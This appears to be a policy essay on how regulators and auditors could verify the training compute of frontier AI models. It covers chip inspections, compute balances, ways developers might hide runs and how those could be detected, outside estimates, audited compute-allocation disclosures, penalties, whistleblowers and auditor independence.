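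Shavit estimated that the inspections would be feasible worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

Later researchers have worried more about the chips than about the number of inspectors. Erben and colleagues thought in 2025 that Shavit's system could be highly effective once the technology existed. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current or next-generation chips would stop a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips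 they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Researchers have responded by proposing to move the recording out of the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, which could save the snapshots and destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also consider network taps and power sensors, partly because security engineers could design these devices without worrying about the speed of the AI chips.

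In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Shavit's sampling mathematics has held up well. The difficulty is building a log that the chip's owner can't falsify and a test that detects a false history.

### Padding the declared work

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared compute into accounting for the use of known data centres and making sure there are no unknown ones. A developer will hide its run wherever detection is less likely, so a scheme is only as strong as the weaker of these two tasks. The developer could also split a run evenly between known and unknown data centres, so Baker and colleagues would set the limit for each task at, for example, half the overall limit.

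Counting chip-hours in a known data centre is fairly simple, since electricity meters at the servers can show when the chips are active. It is much harder to establish that the declared work filled those hours, and a developer hiding a run has a reason to overstate its chips' other work. Proofs that a company did at least the work it promised are useful here, because chip-hours spent on that work can't have been used for a hidden run.

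Baker and colleagues list several ways to inflate declared work. A developer could claim to have done a job ten times when it did it once and copied the result. It could submit a program full of calculations that serve no purpose, and skip them when it runs the real version. Or it could declare that a large model answered customers' requests when a method that needs less compute can predict the answers.

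To prevent this, inspectors could search for near-identical jobs and expect developers to reuse stored results instead of repeating work. They could also ask for intermediate results, which a developer who only predicted the answers wouldn't have. Baker and colleagues consider useless calculations the hardest to detect, because inspectors would have to analyse the program itself.

Some repeated computation is legitimate, which makes hidden runs harder to detect. During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory. If the software repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter for each token, instead of the six in the usual formula. A developer that falsely claimed to do this could hide a quarter of the computing its chips did during declared training. In the example, that is 27.5 million chip-hours,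 or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Inspectors could forbid such repetition, but that would make legitimate training considerably less efficient. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of operations the chips perform to operations that count.

The inspector can also count chip-hours and assume that the developer did its declared work efficiently, dividing the declared operations by a high estimate of what a chip can do in an hour. A developer then can't gain hidden hours by working faster than it admits, but an honest developer may look guilty. If our developer trained at 38% utilisation and the inspector assumed 43%, the declared work would account for only 97 million of the 110 million chip-hours. The other 13 million would be enough for an undeclared run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations, even though no such run took place. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors help such developers improve their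 efficiency, perhaps with compensation. That may suit a treaty between governments, but a company seems unlikely to welcome a regulator's advice on its training code.

A third approach would compare each chip's power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. This might reveal an unusual job, unless the developer can fit the declared work into fewer hours without changing the pattern.

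A developer with mixed hardware could also hide work by misreporting which machine did which job. Suppose one server can do either 100 units of job X or 200 of job Y, and a second can do 200 of X or 100 of Y. The developer declares 100 units of each job, and says that the first server did X and the second did Y. In fact the first did Y and the second did X, so the developer completed 200 units of each. Both servers were busy the whole time, but half of their work is missing from the declaration. Inspectors would have to require developers to assign jobs to machines efficiently, or assume that they did.

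### When a shortfall is large enough to matter

Nuclear inspectors have dealt for decades with accounts that don't balance exactly. A plant's operators record the uranium or plutonium that arrives and leaves, and from time to time they measure what is there. The European Nuclear Society's glossary defines *material unaccounted for* as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the books.

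The difference is rarely zero, because measurements are inexact and some material gets stuck in pipes, so inspectors have to compare it with the error they would expect. If the books show 100 kilograms and the plant contains 99.4, the missing 0.6 kilograms is unremarkable if the standard error is 0.5 kilograms but significant if it is 0.1.

The same test shows how precise a compute balance would have to be. Suppose the standard error is 3% for declared training and 10% for both other use and idle time. In the example, that comes to 3.3, 7.6 and 2.3 million chip-hours. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the unaccounted compute is

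√(3.3² + 7.6² + 2.3²) ≈ 8.6 million chip-hours

The 7 million unaccounted chip-hours are therefore well within the normal error. An inspector who accepts false alarms in 5% of cases would investigate only if more than 14 million were unaccounted for. A hidden run would have to use about 28 million chip-hours, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP, to have a 95% chance of triggering an investigation. The inspector could therefore use this balance to enforce California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not the European one of 10^25. With ten times as many chips and the same percentage errors, the smallest run the inspector could reliably detect would be 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is too large to enforce either threshold.

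These percentages are only illustrative, but the error for serving customers may well be larger than 10%. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software.

A partial remedy comes from nuclear accountancy, where inspectors divide sites into areas and calculate a separate balance for each. If our developer's chips were in ten data centres of 10,000 chips each, a run of 10^25 in one of them would take up a third of that site's capacity and be easy to notice. To hide it, the developer would have to spread the run thinly over several sites, which is more difficult and involves more people.

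The comparison with a nuclear plant is less helpful here because measurement errors at a plant partly cancel out, at least if nobody manipulates the instruments, while a dishonest developer can push every entry in the same direction. If the developer overstated the chip-hours for training, other use and idle time by one standard error each, it could hide 13 million chip-hours, enough for an unreported run of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

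The more basic problem is that a chip can do something different every hour. If plutonium goes missing, the shortfall remains, and inspectors can weigh the remaining stock again. The IAEA does this when a result is unclear, although it takes time and money. But a chip can train an undeclared model at three o'clock and answer customers' questions at four. Inspectors who count the chips the next day will find all 100,000 in place. They can't go back and measure what the chips did earlier, so someone has to collect the evidence while the chips are working.

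An inspector with an unclear result therefore has to look for other evidence or watch more closely in future. Baker and colleagues suggest steps ranging from asking for an explanation to inspecting more chips and, in extreme cases, demanding that the developer switch off its clusters during an investigation. They also consider partial penalties for unclear results. Without such penalties, a developer could keep each period's shortfall just below the alarm level and use the unreported compute from several periods for one large run.

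### Chips outside the register

A balance can't include chips that nobody registered. Scher and Thiergart would deal with this by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which can be hard to find. The supply chain has few manufacturers, so governments can watch it more easily than they can watch every large building.

Regulators could also look for omitted runs through cloud companies' customers. Erben and colleagues discuss a rule that would require cloud companies to identify anyone with access to a large amount of compute, much as banks must identify customers to prevent money laundering. The companies might record who ultimately owns the customer and what the customer wants the chips for. A regulator could then ask a customer that has enough chips for a large run but has declared no model to submit a balance.

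Erben and colleagues suggest finding clusters that companies own by combining public announcements, compulsory reports and information from chip sellers about large orders. Satellite images and energy data could reveal others. The researchers would reserve the more intrusive methods for companies that regulators suspect of persistent fraud.

A determined government could hide a data centre underground or even under water. But Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build underwater data centres, and that their employees might talk. Large AI projects also involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Builders, electricians and suppliers may know about a site too. Protected channels for whistleblowers could therefore work sooner than new hardware, though Baker and colleagues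 expect them to become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Splitting a run among several owners makes it harder to find, because each owner contributes only a small share of its chips. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from their combined stock of chips, which takes many more inspections. If the owners are in different countries, this works only when all those countries cooperate.

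Small sites also make it harder to find runs that were left out. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 59 days, and 20 such sites working together could complete one of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many places with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

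Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links inside it and a slow one to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to customers but not the updates that a large training run needs to exchange. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

A register of AI chip clusters needs a minimum cluster size. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same theoretical computing power as 33 H100s, so a register that tried to cover every cluster of a few dozen AI chips would also have to track people's gaming computers.

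## What auditors and outside estimates can establish

Chip registers, tamper-proof logs and network taps would take years to build and install. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes, as a non-expert, that the technical tools aren't ready to use. Countries that agreed to pause training today would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites.

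Governments and the public could use some weaker checks much sooner, because these need only documents, existing records and people to examine them. Each check either requires trusting someone other than the developer or gives the developer a stronger reason to tell the truth.

| Check | What it can establish | Whom the public must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing several estimates of one run | Whether the figures contradict each other | Whoever supplies the inputs, often the developer |
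| Outside estimates | A rough range | The estimators and their sources |
| Audited compute allocation | How a company divided its compute | The auditor, and partly the company's logs |
| Legal filing | What a company will risk a lawsuit over | The company, which faces penalties for lying |
| Whistleblower's report | That a record is false or missing | The employee and whoever investigates |

### Four estimates of the same run

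A developer would submit two estimates itself, one based on its hardware and one based on its model. Erben and colleagues suggest adding others, because a false report is harder to construct if it has to agree with several estimates. A regulator could estimate chip-hours from the electricity used in training, using data from the developer's technical documentation or environmental reports. It could also make an estimate from the model's performance.

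A regulator can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores by using scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as developers use more compute. Loss predicts scores on tests of ability, so the regulator can estimate the loss from the scores, and the compute from the loss, without asking for trade secrets. The result is imprecise because loss falls so slowly as compute increases. In a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, loss was proportional to compute to the power of about −0.05. By that rule, a model with a 5% lower loss would appear to have used about 2.8 times as much compute.

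Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but reports 9 × 10^25. It understates its chip-hours and training tokens by a quarter, and attributes a quarter of the electricity to customers' requests. The first three estimates, based on chip-hours, tokens and electricity, then all give 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can ignore the fourth, based on the model's loss, because using a quarter less compute would raise the loss by only about 1.4%.

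The regulator is more likely to catch a false report if one input comes from outside the developer, such as a cloud company's bill. But Erben and colleagues set a very lenient limit, treating only a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A developer that used 9 × 10^26 FLOP could report 9.5 × 10^25, just below California's threshold, and an accurate outside figure would still be less than ten times the reported one. With a limit of three, the regulator would catch this and, judging by the 23 models that Erben and colleagues compared, would rarely accuse an honest developer.

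Erben and colleagues suggest using performance to spot-check models that developers report as clearly below the threshold. This works only for models that the regulator can test. Anthropic's published loss chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Outsiders had no access to these models, so they couldn't have used test scores to estimate their training compute.

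### What outsiders can work out

Outside estimates of one model's training compute can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Estimates of a whole company's compute are better, because data centres and large chip orders are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives these estimates as ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta. Epoch's researchers combine developers' statements about power capacity with financial filings, other analysts' estimates and their own study of large data centres.

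Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at roughly 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. The estimate is fairly precise, but it combines research, training and serving customers, so it gives only an upper limit for any one run. All five developers together probably used less than half of the total. A regulator that watched only these five would therefore miss most of the chips that could train a model.

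A company's total compute depends on what the estimator counts. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their models through cloud partners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20% and didn't pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, so similar work can count towards one developer's total but not the other's.

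Financial figures can also be used to estimate how a company divides its compute. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 starts from press reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. The other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, presumably paid for running models for customers. According to the same reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch AI treats as the cost of research and development (R&D) compute. By this estimate, R&D accounted for about 60% of the combined compute spending.

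Anthropic has since disclosed its own split of compute spending in the registration statement that US companies file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. The difference from the 2025 estimate could mean that the estimate was wrong or that Anthropic changed its spending.

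Even an exact bill would provide little information about individual runs. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $7 million, less than 0.1% of $8.9 billion.

Vladimir Nesov's revised estimate in backslashN's thread shows how much a careful estimate of one model's training compute can change. The original assumptions, 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, give 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP by the usual formula. The revised assumptions, 450 billion and 60, give 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which moves the estimate from above California's threshold to below it.

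Nesov published the assumptions, so readers can replace any of them and redo the calculation. They would need someone with access to the company's records to find out which version is right.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed giving auditors this access. The group wants companies to slow the development of more capable models, and outsiders to be able to check that they have. Lifland (2026) made the general case in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and a week later Dean and Larsen described how companies could carry out the proposal.

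A company would first log every job on its chips. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for R&D would also identify the code and datasets, and link to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For answers to customers, the log would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later used the answer in training. It would also include the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping one.

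The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI classifiers and employees would sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also improves safety. The company would also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks that aren't yet in use.

Every two weeks or so, the developer would publish the resulting shares with its methods, its chip conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It would have to mention possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

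Dean and Larsen give two example disclosures, one from a company that isn't holding back and one from a company that has moved compute away from capabilities.

| Use of compute | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

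The remaining 1% or 2% is compute for answers to customers that the company later trains on, which counts towards capabilities.

An auditor can't confirm any model's training compute from these percentages. If the company in the first column had 100,000 H100s, its capabilities R&D would use about 21.5 million chip-hours in two weeks, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That compute could be part of one large run or spread across thousands of small experiments. With the log behind the percentages, an auditor could follow the links between jobs, find all the runs that led to a released model and add up their chip-hours. To convert chip-hours to FLOP, the auditor would also need the log to include each job's utilisation and number format, which Dean and Larsen don't list.

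### What the auditor would check

According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see matches the claimed allocation, and that the company isn't using other compute that the auditor can't see. Like the balance of chip-hours, the second task requires an inventory of chips as well as the log.

The 30 published descriptions would help with the first task. If 10% of the compute outside capabilities work had a false label, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. At 2%, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the false label from the description, and the public would have to trust that the auditor had drawn the sample fairly.

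Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. They don't say in their summary of the claim what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all of a developer's compute, the developer could hide training runs within it. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s over 90 days, a run of 10^25 FLOP needed 3.3% of the developer's capacity, so with 6% it would take seven weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 16 months, or seven weeks for a company with ten times as many chips.

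If the 6% instead refers to capabilities R&D alone, it comes to 3.8% of all compute in the first example disclosure. That is still enough to hide the smaller run, and it is nearly as much as the company's whole share for other R&D.

An error of this size is easier to accept for Dean and Larsen's purpose. A company that claimed to have cut capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20% might have cut it only to 26%, which would still be a large reduction. The same audit could be precise enough to verify a slowdown but not to enforce a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

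### Arguments for and against disclosure

Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs such audits. Without them, a company could follow a rule when using the compute that inspectors watch and break it when using the rest. This applies even to promises that don't mention compute. For example, a company that promised to monitor all its AI agents could turn the monitoring off on hidden machines. Anthropic's promise to delay its next pretraining run is an obvious case where an audit would help.

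Governments could instead limit companies based on how risky their models are. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers this ideal if done well, but warns that risk assessments are subjective, which makes the system more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Dean and Larsen add that audits would let competitors and the public believe a company that says it is slowing down. If companies test the process voluntarily, a later law would also be quicker to write.

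The categories are the most obvious weakness. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) reply that a definition doesn't have to be perfect if it errs toward counting too much. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but a limit would then also restrict safety research and customers' access to models. Westover and Sheffield would exclude some of these activities, and narrow the exclusions if auditors found them too hard to apply. The equivalent for a model's training total would be to count a doubtful job by default and make the developer justify leaving it out.

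Companies may also object to the work of logging every job, but Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute already, because compute is so expensive. Anthropic has published some of its results, estimating that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 and AI-led research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a short sample, and a company that chooses which week to report can choose a flattering one. A fixed two-week schedule would prevent this.

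Auditors wouldn't necessarily need a log from every chip. Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and they suggest that regulators accept average figures for a whole run. That would make the audit cheaper, but the averages wouldn't be detailed enough for auditors to find a few chips doing something else.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for the public than for the auditor. Lifland would like companies to publish their compute allocations but considers this less necessary than having them verified. A regulator could use a confidential audit to support a decision, but everyone else would learn only that the company had passed. As a compromise, companies could publish percentages without a total, which would show competitors their priorities but not the size of their runs.

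The audit also starts from a log that the company itself writes. Dean and Larsen accept that executives could deceive the auditor, or that employees could conspire without the leadership's knowledge. Bills from cloud companies could help check the log, except at Google and Meta, which own their chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so an auditor could ask their suppliers directly how many chip-hours they sold the two companies and compare the answer with the log.

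Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. Lifland rates his confidence as medium.

### Legal penalties and whistleblowers

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosure where a false statement has legal consequences. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move to financial filings or a new law with stronger penalties. They recommend that a company state explicitly that it hasn't mislabelled capabilities work or used outside compute. An executive who has to approve such a statement will probably want the company's staff to check it first.

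California's law is a weak deterrent because it caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A company that could save $10 million by staying below the threshold would gain from a single false report even if it was certain to pay the fine, unless it lost customers over the scandal. The European AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million.

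Financial filings carry more risk for the company, though no regulator guarantees that they are true. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on the document's accuracy. The risk comes from US law, which lets investors sue over a false statement in the document if it would matter to a reasonable investor. How an $8.9 billion compute bill is divided probably matters to such an investor, but whether one model took 9 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP may not, unless the difference brings the company under a costly law.

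Penalties deter false reports only if someone might discover them, and employees are well placed to do so. Erben and colleagues propose letting staff at developers and cloud companies report violations through secure, anonymous channels. Article 87 of the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, but Erben and colleagues leave open whether this is enough. The special protections in California's law cover employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training jobs might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower protections.

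A hidden run is more likely to be reported if more employees know about it. If 30 employees know and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there is a 60% chance that at least one does. If five know, the chance is 14%.

A whistleblower would be easier to believe if the company had already published a commitment to its records. If an engineer claims that a run in May used 25,000 chips but was logged as using 15,000, the regulator can demand the May log, confirm that it matches the commitment, and compare it with the supplier's bill. Without the commitment, the company could replace the log before anyone asked for it.

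### Who would do the auditing

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. When the law passed, the public couldn't tell which models it covered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported only that outside analysts thought a few models exceeded the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

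A year later, Ziosi and others defended the law's "trust but verify" approach in a Carnegie report as a first step, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. They also concluded that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Their defense partly answers ARI's objection, since the law gives officials something to verify. But officials still can't verify the compute figure until the state requires one and pays someone to check it.

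Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators, who would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors and would monitor how it allocates its compute. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the state has passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

Certified auditors may still depend on the AI companies they audit, because audits can be expensive. Stan describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, into a hack of Hugging Face. The investigation used $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI paid for. METR may have been impartial, but an auditor that depends on a company's money or equipment has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Funding audits through a levy on all large developers, and having a regulator choose the auditor, would weaken that incentive.

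*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate accounts or food supply chains. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This gap should be less of a problem for auditors of compute than for those who judge whether a model is dangerous, because compute can still be measured in chip-hours when a new model appears. Auditors would still have to learn about new chips, number formats and training methods.

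### An auditor's opinion and a public proof

Auditors can establish facts that no published proof can show. They can read the code of an experiment reported as failed and ask the engineers whether they used its parameters later, which could settle whether the job belongs to a particular model. They could also uncover unrecorded runs by comparing the log with invoices, visiting a data centre, and looking for implausible gaps, such as three months in which the log shows no work by a team of 40.

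A public proof covers only the records that the developer has committed to, but anyone can check it without the developer's permission. A journalist or a rival company, for example, can confirm that the hidden figures add up to the published total. When an auditor reports that the figures are correct, outsiders learn only that one organisation believes the figures, and they can't see what it examined, how it settled doubtful cases or whether it missed something.

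An auditor of compute who accepts the developer's copy of a cloud bill would be repeating a serious mistake that financial auditors have made. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion in its accounts turned out not to exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its financial statements for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself, and had not asked a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money.

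The two methods can use the same records. A developer could publish a commitment for each run and then open all of them to an auditor in private. The auditor would compare the figures with logs, bills and staff accounts, and sign the list if it found no errors. Everyone else could then verify that the reported total follows from the signed list, though they would still have to take the auditor's word that the entries were true and that none were missing. A later investigator could also find out exactly which figures the auditor had approved.

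A second auditor could open the same commitments and repeat the work. If each auditor had an 80% chance of noticing a false entry and they worked independently, the chance that both missed it would be 4%. If both relied on the same company log, that chance could be as high as 20%.
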